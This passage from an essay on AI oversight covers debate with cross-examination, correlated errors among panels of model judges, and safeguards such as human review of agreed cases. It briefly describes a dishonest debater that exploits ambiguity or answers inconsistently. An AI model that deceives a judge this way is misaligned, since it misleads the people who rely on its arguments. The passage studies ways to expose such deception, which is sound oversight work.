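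Barnes and colleagues addressed this with cross-examination. A debater can question a copy of the opponent from the time the opponent wrote a claim, and then quote the answer to the judge. Because the copies can't communicate with one another, a dishonest debater must either decide on all the details in advance, which lets the honest debater attack the flawed part, or risk giving inconsistent answers. The researchers could only approximate this with human debaters, for example by using teams of two, but they report that it seemed to help.

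Debate gives a debater a reason to point out an ambiguity only when the other side is exploiting it. A panel of judges doesn't have even that reason. If both debaters read the question the same way and the principal meant something else, neither has a reason to mention the ambiguity.

### Comparing safeguards

Three kinds of safeguard could keep agreement among models from hiding a dispute among people.

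| Safeguard | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Listing possible readings before judging | Readings that the judge can think of | Readings that no model thinks of |
| Using varied interpreters | Readings on which the chosen judges differ | Readings that all of them reject |
| Having people review a sample of agreed cases | Disputes that every model missed | Rare disputes, unless the sample is large |

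Listing readings takes the least work of the three. A judge model could list the ways a rule might be read before seeing any cases, then report which verdicts depend on the reading. The principal could then choose a reading once for each rule instead of once for each case. The main weakness is that models did poorly at listing readings in the Chinese tests, although newer models may do better.

While constructing arguments for wrong answers in the debate experiments, the researchers realized that several of their puzzles were underspecified and that a different answer was quite reasonable. Asking a model to make the best case for the verdict it rejected might similarly improve the lists by turning up readings it would otherwise have left out.

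Varied interpreters are useful only if they really do interpret differently, and choosing models from different companies doesn't ensure this. Kohli estimated how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the total above about 2.6. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered it to 1.9. Rewording the prompt had almost no effect, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

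Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an even higher correlation, 0.56, among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Six leading models were worth 1.9 independent votes, and adding five small open-weight models raised this to 3.8. But the small models were right only about 66% of the time on this test, compared with 89% for the leading ones, so some of their independence may come from random error, which doesn't represent any reading that a person might hold.

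It may therefore be better to assign the readings deliberately. A developer could tell one judge to apply a rule by its wording and another to apply it by its purpose, and look at the cases where their verdicts differ. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a related method for content moderation, in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts conflict, the case goes back to the people who wrote the policy, because the wording may need to change. This method will miss an ambiguity if the model reads every paraphrase the same way.

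Of the three, only human review doesn't depend on a model noticing the second reading. To catch these disputes, reviewers have to look at cases where the judges agreed. Many systems send people only the cases where judges disagree, which would catch just 23% of the disputed texts in the earlier example. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small trusted sample, and their own methods needed about 100 labelled examples.

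The same example can also help decide how to use reviewers' time. About 53 of every 300 agreed cases would be disputed. If one person read each of the 300, the reader would disagree with the models on about 21 of the disputed cases and, by mistake, on about five clear ones. If the same 300 readings were instead spread over 60 cases, with five readers for each, they would find about 10 of the 11 disputed cases in that group. It is therefore more efficient to give many cases to one reader each, then show the cases that produce a disagreement to several more.

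Reviewers should probably read each case before seeing the models' verdict, because a plausible reading can keep people from thinking of another. They should also be able to mark more than one label as reasonable, as response sets allow.
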